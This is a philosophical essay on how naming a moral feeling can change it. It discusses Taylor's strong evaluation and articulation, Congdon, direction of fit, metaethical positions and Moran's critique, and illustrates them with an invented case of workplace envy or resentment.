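# Moral judgments that change what they judge, and whether they can be true

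## Judgments that change what they are about

People often have a moral feeling before they have words for it, and finding the words can change the feeling. The philosopher Charles Taylor called this articulation. He argued that the words help to shape the feeling but can still be faithful or unfaithful to it. Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* (2024) extends the idea from private feelings to moral concepts that a whole society comes to share, such as "sexual harassment". The subject belongs mainly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. It also matters to machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial systems act on moral considerations, because designers who want a system to follow people's values usually have to ask people what those values are, which may change the answer.

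In an invented case, Ruth has worked for eight years in the accounts office of a mid-sized firm. Her manager promotes Paul to run the team. Paul arrived three years after Ruth, and she trained him. Ruth congratulates him, but over the next few weeks she feels an unease she can't name. She is curt with Paul over small things, rereads her old appraisals at night, and feels bad after skipping his celebration lunch. The manager never advertised the post, but Ruth knows that Paul brought in the firm's largest new client last year.

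She could call the feeling envy or resentment. To envy Paul is to be hurt that he has something she would like to have, which need not involve a complaint against anybody. Resentment does involve a complaint, because to resent the promotion is to feel that someone treated her unfairly.

Suppose a friend tells Ruth that she sounds envious, and Ruth agrees. She starts to watch herself for pettiness, and she stops rereading the appraisals because doing so now looks to her like sour grapes. She thinks more about Paul and his ease with clients, and she feels some shame. After a month she has a dull, slightly guilty wish to be in his place. Now suppose the friend says instead that the firm has passed Ruth over, and Ruth agrees. She remembers an earlier post that the manager also filled without telling anyone, and she thinks less about Paul and more about the manager. After a month she is angry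 and wants an explanation. A good explanation might end her anger, whereas it would have done little to ease her envy in the first case.

In both versions the word fits by the end of the month. But Ruth began with the same unease in both, so the fit at the end is poor evidence that the word fitted at the start.

A sailor who calls the sea rough may be right or wrong, but her saying so does not change the waves. The philosopher Linh Mac, another respondent in the symposium on Congdon's book that begins with Gehrman's *Moral Articulation, Practical Reason, and the Problem of Progress*, recounts Congdon's contrast between calling the sea tempestuous and calling one's own emotions tempestuous. Unlike the sea, emotions, desires and vague senses of importance can grow and shift as people find new ways to speak of them.

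An *object-shaping judgment* changes what it is about by being made and accepted, as both of Ruth's do. An *articulation* puts an unclear feeling or sense of importance into words and, in Congdon's phrase, which Mac quotes, "strives to be faithful to an object that it simultaneously transforms". If Ruth picked "envy" because it made a better story at dinner, she might change her feeling just as much, but she would not be articulating it, because she would not be trying to be faithful to it. A judgment is *answerable* to something if that thing can make the judgment correct or mistaken. The sailor's judgment is answerable to the sea. The hard question is whether Ruth's judgment is answerable to her feeling, given that it changes the feeling.

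Describing and articulating are harder to separate than the example of the sea suggests. Mac points to the phrase "unwanted kisses", from Susan Brownmiller's account in her 1999 memoir of what Carmita Wood went through with her boss. Wood belonged to the group of women who coined the term "sexual harassment". "Unwanted kisses" reports both what another person did and how Wood felt about it, so it seems to be neither a plain description nor a full articulation. Congdon accepts that there are mixed cases. He replies that the test is whether the words help to transform their object, and that it doesn't much matter whether the object lies inside or outside the speaker. By that test, "resentment at unfair treatment" is mixed too. It helps to form Ruth's feeling, but it also concerns a decision her manager made before she had any word for it, and her words won't change how he made it.

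Ruth, unlike Wood, doesn't need a new concept. "Envy" and "resentment" are both old words, and her only difficulty is deciding which to accept.

### Fitting the mind to the world, or the world to the mind

Philosophers often sort states of mind by their *direction of fit*, a notion they trace to a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which Miracchi and Carter retell in *Refitting the Mirrors*. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up looking exactly alike, but they differ in what should change if a list doesn't match the purchases. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, also titled *Intention*, explains that the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list and the shopper by changing what is in the basket.

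Belief resembles the detective's list in having a mind-to-world direction of fit. If I believe there is milk in the basket and there is none, I should change my belief. Desire and intention have a world-to-mind direction of fit, like the shopper's list, so if I intend to buy milk and the basket has none, I correct the mismatch by buying some. On the standard theory, which Miracchi and Carter describe in order to attack, every state of mind that is about something has one direction or the other, and that direction determines what counts as success and whether the mind or the world is at fault when they don't match.

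Ruth's judgment fits badly into this scheme. If she is only reporting her feeling, a mismatch between word and feeling means that she should drop the word. If she is resolving how to feel, as when someone decides to be glad for a friend, it means that she should work on the feeling. She seems to be doing some of both. If Anscombe's shopper glimpsed the detective's list, took it for his own and bought whatever was on it, the list and basket would agree perfectly, but not because the detective had recorded the purchases accurately. Ruth is both detective and shopper, so her judgment risks being *self-confirming*, meaning that it fits its object because accepting it changed the object.

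Congdon says outright that articulation belongs under neither heading. Replying to Gehrman, he repeats a claim from his book that in articulation, fitting the mind to the world and fitting the world to the mind are "inseparably at stake". His example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*, about two men in early twentieth-century England trying to make sense of their love for each other. Congdon suggests that Maurice may come to understand what it means to write a love letter only in the course of writing one, rather than first settling what he means to do and then doing it.

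The obvious answer for a defender of the two directions of fit is to split the judgment in two. Timothy Williamson, whose theory is Miracchi and Carter's main target, already does something similar with desire. He treats a desire for something as a belief that it would be good, so the desire has one direction of fit towards the thing wanted and the opposite direction towards the claim that the thing is good. In the same way, Ruth's "this is resentment" might combine a report on how she feels at dinner with a policy for how to go on feeling. The report would be true or false of her feeling that evening, the policy would be wise or foolish, and nothing paradoxical would remain.

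That would work if the feeling the report describes were already fully formed at dinner. Taylor and Congdon doubt that such feelings always are. Ruth's unease was real and definite in some ways (it concerned the promotion, involved Paul, and sent her back to her appraisals), but perhaps it was not yet envy or resentment. If so, "resentment" is not simply true of the feeling as it was then, though it may not be simply false either. How far the split succeeds depends on how definite a feeling is before anyone names it, and that probably varies from case to case.

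Miracchi and Carter give some independent reason to think that Ruth's judgment isn't an isolated case. They argue that many attitudes and purposeful activities, including action, are under both constraints, and that thinking of action as essentially bending the world to one's mind is an ethical mistake as well as a theoretical one. If they are right, the theory of direction of fit was too simple from the start. But this doesn't settle what Ruth should do when the two constraints conflict, or how anyone else can say that she got it wrong.

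### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can be set out as three claims, each of which is attractive taken alone:

1. *Making*: some moral judgments partly make what they are about.
2. *Independence*: a judgment can be true or mistaken only about something that is as it is whatever the judgment says.
3. *Truth*: those moral judgments can be true or mistaken.

These three claims are inconsistent, though any two of them are consistent. If a judgment helps to make its object, then what the object is like depends partly on the judgment. By Independence, the judgment can then be neither true nor mistaken about that object, which contradicts Truth.

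Independence allows for facts that involve minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that the moral status of an action usually depends on mental things, such as the intention behind it or the pain it causes. It also points out that cars exist only because people with minds designed them, yet go on existing whether or not anyone thinks about them. A mechanic can still be wrong about a car. So under Independence, Ruth can be right or wrong about her manager's motives, even though they are mental. Independence causes trouble only when the judgment being assessed has itself shaped what is supposed to settle whether it is correct.

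Three broad positions in metaethics give up different claims. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral judgments are true, and not merely because someone holds them. *Constructivism* is the view that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, rather than on facts independent of such agreement. *Expressivism* is the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as approval and disapproval, rather than beliefs that could be true or false in any substantial sense.

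Most realists would reject Making. They can accept everything in the story about Ruth's feelings and add that the moral judgment is about whether the manager treated her unfairly, not about her feelings. Whether he did doesn't depend on what she decided at dinner. This answer seems right for that question, but it is less convincing when the moral question is about Ruth herself. Suppose she asks whether she is being small-minded towards Paul. That depends partly on what she takes herself to be feeling, which she has just changed by naming it.

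Not every realist has to answer in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true, but only some accounts add that the facts must be independent of human thought and practice. The encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism calls the view "minimal" realism without objectivity and "robust" realism with it. A robust realist has to defend something close to Independence, while a minimal realist can drop it and keep the other two claims.

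Constructivists also oppose Independence, though less directly than it first appears. John Rawls, whose 1980 lectures brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory, held that there are "no such facts apart from the procedure of construction as a whole" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*). Christine Korsgaard draws the same line between two kinds of realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports. "Substantive" realism holds that a procedure for answering moral questions is correct because it tracks truths that were already there, while her own "procedural" realism holds that there are answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. But the judging these views appeal to is idealised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of constructivism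 is that it keeps moral truths independent of people's actual judgments, and what Ruth concedes to a friend over dinner is an actual judgment. So a constructivist can deny that moral truth must lie outside all judging and still deny that Ruth's say-so makes anything true.

A blunter way to drop Independence is to say that thinking makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everyone could be wrong about that, but its value of $1,000 depends on opinion. If everyone thought it was worth more, it would be. A single dealer can still misjudge the price, because it also depends on what the other dealers think. But if Ruth's feeling is whatever she thinks it is, no one else's opinion helps determine it, so she can't be wrong about it.

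Expressivists give up Truth. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of the view, held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, which is neither true nor false. If moral judgments express attitudes, it is unsurprising that voicing them strengthens or redirects those attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that many later expressivists allow moral judgments to be true in a deflationary sense, in which no substantial property separates true sentences from false ones. They can then accept Truth as a way of talking, but not as anything more. But expressivism covers only part of Ruth's case. "The promotion was unfair" may express an attitude, but "what I feel is resentment" looks like an ordinary belief about her own mind, and this is the judgment that most plainly changes what it is about.

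Error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant to be true but never are. They can reject Making because they think there are no moral facts for a judgment to make.

Taylor and Congdon keep Making and Truth and give up Independence. Unlike constructivists, they do so for actual judgments such as Ruth's, so they have to say what a mistake would consist in. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Taylor grants that becoming clear about oneself "changes the object known". He thinks error about oneself is more than a failure to match, because it also involves something like self-delusion or bad faith, a fault in what the person feels as well as in what she knows. Congdon, replying to Gehrman, makes a parallel point about societies, that people who adopt a distorted moral concept go on to remake the world to fit it. Both philosophers assume that some articulations are distorted.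 On that assumption, Ruth could have been wrong at dinner, even though either word would have fitted a month later.

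## Charles Taylor on strong evaluation and articulation

Ruth was ashamed when she agreed that she was envious, because she thinks envy is small-minded. Taylor thinks that judging one's own motives as more or less worthy in this way is a large part of being a responsible person, and he developed his account of articulation while explaining this. He first did so in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he revised as *What is human agency?* (1985). Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, counts it as the only text he devoted entirely to the topic, though Taylor was still using the idea forty years later.

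### Wanting to have a desire

Taylor starts from a distinction that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in 1971 between first-order and second-order desires. A *first-order desire* is for something like a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is about a first-order desire, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. If he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls that a second-order *volition*. Frankfurt thought that other animals have desires and make choices, but that only persons have second-order volitions. He called a creature without them a *wanton*. It acts on its strongest inclination and doesn't care which inclination that is.

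Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, a collection that reprints both Frankfurt's essay and Taylor's, argues that a second-order desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. If the smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it, that alone doesn't show that he sides with the second desire. Someone who had many higher-order desires but didn't care which of them won would be a wanton about those desires. Watson also worries about where higher-order desires come from. The contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned from the start, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. Watson admits that this worry applies to his own view as well.

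Watson proposes separating desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, even though he sees nothing good in doing so at all.

Taylor agrees with Frankfurt that people are distinctive in being able to evaluate their desires, but he thinks there are two quite different ways of doing this, and that only one involves what Ruth was doing when she felt ashamed of her envy.

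### Weak and strong evaluation

In *weak evaluation*, a person ranks options only by how much she wants them or how well they fit together. Taylor's example is a hungry person who puts off eating so that he can both eat and swim. In *strong evaluation*, a person judges desires and ways of living as more or less worthy, by standards that do not depend on what she happens to want. Taylor's example is someone who won't act on spite or envy because he thinks such motives are base.

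The two differ in what counts against the rejected option. The swimmer puts off lunch only because of a clash in the timetable, and if the clash went away he would have no reason to wait. But when someone stands his ground because running away would be cowardly, no change in the arrangements would let him be brave and also do the cowardly thing, because part of what he means by "brave" is the contrast with "cowardly".

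How much a person cares doesn't determine which kind of evaluation she is making. A family might agonise over where to spend its one holiday of the year while considering only what everyone would enjoy. Strong evaluation also extends beyond morality in the narrow sense. Meijer points out that it can apply to emotions, characters and whole styles of life as well as desires, and the contrasts he quotes from Taylor include "profound and superficial" as well as "virtuous and vicious". Someone who thinks she has wasted her thirties is evaluating strongly even if she doesn't think she has wronged anyone.

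In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor says that the standards involved in strong evaluation are "not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices". We can see what he means by imagining that a desire disappears. In Meijer's ice cream example, if I preferred vanilla yesterday and feel like strawberry today, yesterday's preference gives me no reason to choose vanilla now. But if I stopped caring whether people drown, I couldn't just say that I didn't feel like caring today. In Taylor's words, which Meijer quotes, I would be "shown up as insensitive or brutish or morally perverse".

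This is good evidence of how such standards look to the people who hold them, but weaker evidence that the standards are independent of what anyone wants. A strict upbringing might leave people with desires they would be horrified to lose, and the horror could also be a product of the upbringing. Taylor replies that people who try to explain strong evaluation away like this still evaluate strongly themselves. His favourite target is the utilitarian who tries to build ethics out of the desires people happen to have, yet treats concern for everyone's happiness as a nobler motive than greed. This reply works against many utilitarians, but not against someone who stops calling any motive nobler than another.

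Taylor thinks there could hardly be such a person. He holds that an agent who only weighed desires would be impossibly shallow, and that full human agency requires seeing one's life against a background of distinctions of worth. Laitinen (2008), in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, examines this claim at length and notes that Taylor thinks anyone without such a framework would be in an "identity crisis", a label Laitinen finds potentially misleading. Taylor's claim is ambitious, but the account of articulation depends only on the weaker claim that many people, like Ruth, judge their motives by standards of worth.

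### The argument against radical choice

Perhaps the worth of a motive depends on what a person chooses rather than on what she wants. Jean-Paul Sartre held something like this. He thought there was no ranking of ways of living outside us, so each of us ultimately has to choose values without a decisive reason. Taylor calls this *radical choice*. Sartre's best-known case is a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the fighting of 1940, and his mother now lived only for him. He had to decide whether to stay with her or leave to join the Resistance. Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle the question, and told him that he was free and would have to choose.

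In the essay that Watson reprints, Taylor agrees that this is a real dilemma. What he disputes is where it came from. The argument goes as follows:

1. The student is torn because his mother has a claim on him and the fight against the occupation does too. Whichever way he goes, he will fail to meet a claim that he takes seriously.
2. Suppose that he had created both claims by radical choice. He could then end the dilemma whenever he liked, by declaring one of them void.
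3. He could also make new dilemmas at will. He could decide that going out for an ice cream was an agonising moral question, and a minute later decide that it wasn't.
4. Nobody can do this, and a dilemma that one could switch off wouldn't be a dilemma.
5. So even if nothing but a groundless choice can settle what the student does, he is choosing between two claims that he did not choose.

A follower of Sartre might say that the claims came from earlier choices. The student once decided to be a devoted son, and that commitment now binds him as a promise would. But a promise binds someone only if he ought to keep his promises. If the student chose that standard as well, he can take it back. If he didn't, then there is at least one standard that he never chose.

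Taylor also asks what a radical choice would be like for the person making it. Suppose the student puts aside everything he thinks about mothers and occupations, since the choice is meant to establish what those things are worth. He then has no basis for choosing. He may find himself walking to the station, but it is hard to see why this would count as a choice. Suppose instead that he goes by which life appeals to him more. Then he is weighing his desires, as the hungry swimmer did, and hasn't decided anything about worth. Taylor thinks that who a person is consists partly in the evaluations she has to rely on when she deliberates. He concludes that someone who stepped back from all her evaluations in order to choose among them would have no identity left.

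The argument leaves open whether the claims on the student are genuine. He might feel bound to his mother because of how she raised him, or because natural selection favoured people who looked after their relatives, and his dilemma would be just as painful as if the claims were genuine. Sartre could also reply that the student is deceiving himself when he treats the claims as given. Taylor can fairly say that the example gripped Sartre's readers only because they too took both claims seriously. This is a strong point against the example, but it less clearly refutes Sartre's general view.

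### Putting a sense of importance into words

Taylor proposes instead that strong evaluations articulate a sense people already have of what is worthy or important. That sense is largely inarticulate, and often confused or half-formed. Trying to express it faithfully gives it a definite shape it didn't have before, whereas a simple description, such as the sailor's description of the sea, doesn't change its object.

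He adds that an articulation changes people's access to what they are articulating, and can make some of it easier to notice and the rest inaccessible. When Ruth accepts the description "envy", her comparisons with Paul become vivid, and she stops thinking about the unadvertised post, which might have led her to question the word.

Taylor gives the example of a man who is trying to lose weight and craves cream cakes. At first he sees this as a struggle for dignity. He wants to be someone who isn't at the mercy of his appetite, and he despises himself when he gives in. Then someone persuades him to see it as a matter of getting the most satisfaction overall. Cream cakes make him fat and ruin his health, which stops him enjoying other things, so they aren't worth it. He still wants to stop eating them, but he has moved from strong evaluation to weak evaluation, because his aim is now satisfaction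 rather than self-respect. A lapse that would once have humiliated him now only means less satisfaction overall.

Taylor considers a version of this story in which nothing really changes. The man had a desire to resist cake with some childish shame attached to it, and the shame is no longer attached. Taylor replies that even in this version the shame doesn't survive the change, but disappears or becomes something quite different.

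Taylor insists that the man could be right or wrong to accept the new account, since interpretations of oneself can be more or less truthful, and can be self-deluding. The man may have needed to stop tormenting himself. He may also have talked himself out of something he cared about because it was hard to live up to. If so, he has a *misarticulation*, an articulation that distorts its object and may remake it in the distorted form.

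In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor had already argued against two simpler accounts of how words relate to feelings. One holds that words only label feelings that would exist without them. But people who acquire a subtler vocabulary for emotions often seem to acquire a subtler emotional life, and a good novel can make a reader aware of an emotion new to her. Taylor doesn't think we can neatly separate getting better at identifying an emotion from becoming able to feel it. The other account holds that thinking we have a feeling is enough to make it so. But he points out that we can't make ourselves accept just any new definition of what we feel, and that other people may judge a definition we gladly accept to be inauthentic or wrong-headed.

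People cannot accept some descriptions of their own feelings, which suggests that something constrains the descriptions. Ruth could not have talked herself into calling her unease delight. But whether a person accepts a word is a weak test of whether it is true. People resist some true words out of embarrassment and easily accept flattering ones. Ruth was ready to accept either "envy" or "resentment".

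Taylor makes a more useful claim in the same essay, that people already live with a rough interpretation of their situation before they put it into words. He holds that anyone who wants to improve on that interpretation should look at how those people behave as well as at what they say about themselves. Ruth was rereading her old appraisals before her friend suggested anything. Her rereading fits better with a worry about whether the firm had judged her fairly than with a wish for Paul's ease with clients, though it might also fit wounded pride. Because she did this before the feeling was named, naming it can't alter the evidence. Taylor says less about exactly how an interpretation changes a feeling, and Richard Moran later criticised him on this point.

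### Responsibility for what one never chose

Taylor thinks that people are partly responsible for their strong evaluations, even though they don't choose them, because articulations help to shape what they articulate. He gives two reasons for this.

For Taylor, what people can see in moral matters depends on their character. If I misread a thermometer, nobody thinks worse of my character. But if I can't see that my jokes humiliate a colleague, even after a friend explains it, people will consider that a fault in my character.

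Taylor also holds that evaluations are always open to revision. When a person describes what matters most to her, she is trying to put something obscure into words, and a better description might change her for the better as well as correct her opinion. Since she could reexamine her evaluations, she bears some responsibility if she doesn't. Taylor limits this responsibility to what she can change through fresh insight.

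These grounds lead to different judgments of a fanatic. His blindness to other people's suffering seems to count heavily against him on the first. On the second, he may be unable to take in any insight that would change him, in which case he seems less responsible than someone with milder views. Perhaps we can judge his character harshly and still think that there is little he could now do about it. But that splits responsibility into two things, and Taylor tends to treat it as one.

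People usually have second thoughts without questioning their deeper standards. Ruth can ask whether it was petty to skip Paul's lunch without asking whether pettiness matters. But she might go on to ask whether recognition at work deserves the place she has given it in her life, or whether what she has always called self-respect is really pride. Taylor calls this *radical re-evaluation*. Ruth is now questioning the terms in which she would normally settle such questions, and she has no deeper standard to measure them against. She has to start with the formulations she has, go back to the sense of what matters that they were meant to express, and be ready to find that they misstate it, perhaps badly. This is very different from what Sartre told his student to do, because Ruth is trying to see something, however dimly, and could fail.

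Taylor can also apply re-evaluation to the citizens of *Brave New World*. A state that can condition people to have second-order desires could presumably also condition them to have strong evaluations, such as finding solitude contemptible. The main thing the citizens lack is a way to reconsider, since the state has taken away the books and the discontent that might have prompted them to. But Watson's worry then applies to re-evaluation itself, because a cleverer state might encourage people to re-examine their values regularly and condition what they find when they do.

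### Shame as a claim about one's situation

Ruth can be wrong about more than a word only if her feeling itself can be mistaken, unlike an itch. *Self-interpreting animals* (1985) explains in stages what Taylor means by saying that human beings interpret themselves, starting with emotions. He argues that to feel an emotion is to experience one's situation as having a certain *import*, his term for a way in which something can matter to someone. For example, to be afraid is to experience something as dangerous, and to be ashamed is to experience something about oneself as shameful.

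This means the emotion can be mistaken. "This is shameful" doesn't mean the same as "I feel ashamed", because either can be true without the other. A man may be ashamed of his shrill voice and later decide that it was never shameful. Another man may feel no shame about cheating his sister out of an inheritance, even though doing so is shameful.

Shame also differs from fear of a falling rock. The rock threatens anything with a body, whatever that creature thinks of itself. A voice can be shameful only for someone who has a sense of dignity and some idea of how he appears to others, and even a complete physical account of the sound would not mention that it was shameful. Taylor calls imports like shamefulness *subject-referring*. He thinks we understand what matters in a human life largely through the feelings that respond to these imports, so we couldn't dismiss those feelings as unreliable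 and work out what matters from a neutral position.

A difficulty arises when people keep an emotion they reject. A woman who is sure that there is nothing shameful about being poor may still blush when a shop declines her card. If her shame were simply a belief, she would be contradicting herself. Her shame is more plausibly an appearance, like the bent look of a straight stick in water, which persists even for people who know the stick is straight. Taylor can accept this, because he allows that people may feel an import they don't endorse. The shame is still mistaken if there is nothing shameful about being poor, but the woman isn't deceived by it.

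So Ruth may misname her feeling, or she may name it correctly but have a feeling that her situation doesn't warrant. If she feels resentment, it is unwarranted provided the manager treated her fairly, and there is some evidence that he did, since Paul brought in the firm's largest new client. If she feels envy, the manager's conduct has no bearing on whether it is warranted.

So when Ruth accepts one word over the other, she also changes what would make her feeling mistaken. That is partly why misnaming a feeling matters so much. If she wrongly settles on envy, she may never ask how the manager made his decision, because her feeling no longer depends on the answer.

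### People who don't talk about their values

Taylor's agents have a large vocabulary for motives and use it to examine their own. Owen Flanagan and others have objected that plenty of people with firm characters are not like this. A farmer might sit up all night with a neighbour's sick cow and, when asked why, say "you just do". He hasn't compared noble and base motives, but it would be absurd to think him shallower than someone who had.

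The best reply is that strong evaluation doesn't have to be articulate. Taylor says that we articulate a largely inarticulate sense of what matters, so people must have that sense before they have the words. Replying to critics in 1994, he denied that people must have articulated a strong evaluation and reflected on it in order to act on it. We can tell that the farmer isn't just doing what he feels like, because he would think less of a man who went home to bed and would be ashamed to have done so himself.

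This seems right, but it makes a difficulty for Taylor. In *What is human agency?*, he presents the strong evaluator as more articulate than the person who merely weighs desires, who can't say much more than that he likes one option better. Someone who says "You just do" hasn't said much more than that either. If the vocabulary is optional, Taylor can't rely on it to tell the two kinds of people apart, and he has to look at whom they admire and what would shame them. Those signs are harder to read and depend more on the observer's interpretation, which could be wrong in all the ways that Ruth's could.

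### Creating and interpreting

Blattberg (2007), in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, accuses Taylor of blurring the difference between creating something and interpreting it. Interpreters can't make things up, because they must be faithful to what they interpret. Artists, who work from inspiration, have no such obligation, and they often can't explain why they made something a certain way, because often there was no reason. Yet Taylor has described interpretation as "creating" or "inventing" meaning as well as discovering it. If he means this, a person who puts her values into words might be creating them or interpreting them, and the difference would matter a great deal, because only an interpretation has to be faithful to what she already values.

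Blattberg thinks the difference has moral consequences. When people interpret, they try to reconcile the things they care about, whereas creation begins by damaging some of those things, because inspiration needs an opening. He also argues that *hypergoods*, Taylor's name for the fundamental goods on which people base their moral frameworks, are works of art rather than interpretations.

Taylor can answer much of this. He demands the same fidelity of articulations that Blattberg demands of interpreters. In *Sources of the Self*, he says that people often discover what makes sense of their lives by inventing a way to express it. Similarly, someone translating a French poem has to invent a line of English verse, and it can still be a bad translation. Blattberg accepts that interpretation reformulates meaning and can produce something new, so he can't object to novelty as such. He needs a case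 where the novelty isn't faithful to anything, and Taylor would agree that this isn't an articulation.

But requiring fidelity doesn't enable us to tell when someone has achieved it. Suppose Ruth comes to see herself as someone who has always stood up for fairness. This may be a faithful account of something she never had words for, or she may have made up an attractive new character for herself. Once she has lived by it for a while, she can't settle the question by looking inward, because an invention would feel as much like her as the truth would. She could look at what she did before, including whether she said anything when the manager filled that earlier post.

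Evidence of this sort won't always be available. A banker who gives up her career to nurse the dying may say that she always knew, underneath, that this was what mattered. Her colleagues remember twenty years in which she showed no sign of it. Taylor would want to say that she has finally articulated something, and Blattberg that she has been inspired. Her past conduct seems to favour Blattberg, but she now says that same conduct was a mistake.

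## Ways in which a judgment can change its object

Taylor says that finding words for a feeling helps to shape it. "Shape" could mean at least four things here, and some leave more room for error than others.

In the simplest case, the judgment causes the change. Sam lies awake the night before his driving test, notices his heart racing and thinks, "I'm anxious." The thought makes him more anxious. We can recognise a causal effect by asking whether anything could have prevented the change once the judgment was made. If Sam's brother had rung at that moment with a funny story, Sam would still have judged that he was anxious, but the judgment might not have made him more anxious.

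A judgment can also make something so. If I look at the timetable and conclude that I'll take the early train, then I intend to take it, even if I end up missing it, because reaching this sort of conclusion is forming the intention. Promising is similar, except that it requires saying something to another person. Merely believing that I promised isn't enough, because I may have misremembered.

A new description can give people new ways of acting and feeling. In 1950 nobody could tell her employer that she was a high-functioning autistic person and ask for a quieter desk. The philosopher Ian Hacking asks whether people could experience themselves as high-functioning autistic people, and deal with others as such, before the description existed.

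The meaning of the word may instead have changed, so that the old and new judgments are about different things. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), Hacking notes that the first large, well-designed count of autistic children, in Camberwell in London, found 4.5 in every 10,000, whereas national surveys in the United States later found 57. Autism may have become more common, or doctors may have widened the definition. We can test for the second by applying the old criteria to the new cases. If the rate then fell back to about 4.5, it would seem that only the definition had changed.

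Several of these things could happen to Ruth at once. Watching herself for pettiness may make her more envious, and she may also decide to stop competing with Paul.

### Moran's examination of Taylor

Richard Moran took up Taylor's claim in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about self-knowledge. He wanted to explain how interpreting oneself can change one's state of mind, while keeping the ordinary assumption that there are facts about a person's mind and that she can get them wrong. He also wanted to explain why only her own interpretation can change it in this way. If Ruth's friend concludes that Ruth is envious but says nothing, Ruth's feeling doesn't change.

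Moran first separates Taylor's claim from a more familiar one about vocabulary. Someone who doesn't distinguish shame from embarrassment isn't a good candidate for feeling either one in particular, whereas someone who can't tell a heart murmur from heartburn can still have either. According to Moran, this is because shame, unlike a heart murmur, is itself a way of understanding one's situation and so requires concepts. This shows only that people need certain concepts to have certain feelings. It doesn't follow that any particular description they give of themselves is right, or even that it changes anything, and a large emotional vocabulary might help someone deceive himself.

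Moran also doesn't think a person has to see herself as envious to be envious, since that would rule out envying someone without knowing it. An envious person probably needs certain thoughts about herself and the person she envies, but "I am envious" needn't be one of them.

Taylor seems to claim that adopting a new interpretation is enough to make a difference. On a strong reading, the interpretation makes itself true. Moran finds some cases that fit this reading. If a husband sees his marriage as a failure, it is to that extent a failure, because a marriage can't be wholly successful when one partner regards it as a trap. He may exaggerate how bad things are, but he can't be simply mistaken. Similarly, a person who takes herself to be ambivalent about her work is at least somewhat ambivalent.

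But the opposite judgments don't work this way. The husband can't make his marriage happy by believing it is, and nobody becomes wholehearted by believing she is. Moran explains this by how we define the states, since wholeheartedness requires the complete absence of doubt, while ambivalence requires only some doubt. This also makes the result less gloomy than it sounds, because the ambivalence someone creates by thinking herself ambivalent may be no more than a passing thought.

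Believing that one has an attitude doesn't usually give one the attitude, though ambivalence is an exception. A man may sincerely believe that he has forgiven his brother, yet leave the room whenever his brother rings. His belief doesn't amount to forgiveness, because it is only a view about himself, and forgiveness would involve a change in how he regards his brother.

On a more modest reading of Taylor's claim, a new interpretation changes a person's state in some way, but not necessarily in the way that would make the interpretation true. Moran compares two people who are both grateful to a benefactor. One thinks his gratitude is simple and innocent, while the other thinks all gratitude contains resentment. They will probably feel and act differently, and we couldn't describe either man's gratitude properly without mentioning what he thinks of it. But either man could be wrong, since the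 second man's gratitude doesn't become resentful merely because he believes it is.

Moran thinks this difference is partly a matter of logic. When we ask about someone's gratitude, we are asking about his whole attitude towards his benefactor, not about a separate item inside him. That attitude includes what he thinks about being grateful, so if he reinterprets his gratitude, his overall state changes simply because it now includes the new interpretation.

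This seems correct, but it supports less than Taylor claims. By this reasoning, even a wildly mistaken belief about oneself partly constitutes one's state. Taylor thinks that a new understanding can change the feeling itself, and Moran agrees that Taylor means more than the logical point.

### Believing a description

Moran suspects that words like "interpret" and "describe" make the change seem more mysterious than it is. I can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt, as an exercise, without changing my mind about who painted it. If describing an emotion without believing the description could change it, people could change their emotions whenever they liked, which Taylor denies. For Moran, a new description of my feeling changes it only if I believe the description. I can't believe something just because it would be convenient, since belief depends on what I take to be true.

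If a man feels guilty about his father's death and then comes to believe he did nothing wrong, his guilt will normally give way to relief, and perhaps to some embarrassment at having felt guilty for so long. Emotions can respond to beliefs because they are about something. A toothache isn't about anything, so learning more about it rarely makes it hurt less. Emotions don't always respond to beliefs, though, and a person with a phobia can stay afraid of something they believe is harmless.

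Moran points out that the man's new belief doesn't alter his earlier guilt. He did feel guilty, and now he feels something else. So a person can change how she feels by understanding herself better, even if what she felt before was definite. This challenges Taylor's view that the original feeling is often inchoate. Ruth's unease may have been inchoate, but we can't infer that just because it changed when she named it.

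### Deciding what to feel

So far Moran has treated the new belief as one that a person might hold about anyone, but he thinks the special role of self-interpretation comes from a different kind of question. If I say "I don't know how I feel about that", I may mean that I have a feeling I can't identify. Moran imagines a man who keeps noticing something like jealousy when he sees a certain woman with other people, although he didn't think he had any particular feelings for her. To find out what he feels, he can look for evidence in his past behaviour. Moran calls this a *theoretical* question. I may instead mean that I don't know what to feel, because I haven't made up my mind. Moran calls this a *deliberative* question, and its answer is more like a decision than a discovery.

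Someone who answers a deliberative question has to think mainly about the world. Moran takes this point from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I answer by considering whether there will be one, not by examining myself for signs of a belief. Philosophers call this feature of belief *transparency*. Moran argues that logic doesn't guarantee it, because I could learn from a therapist that I believe something I would never say. Transparency holds when my reasons for thinking there will be a war determine whether I believe it.

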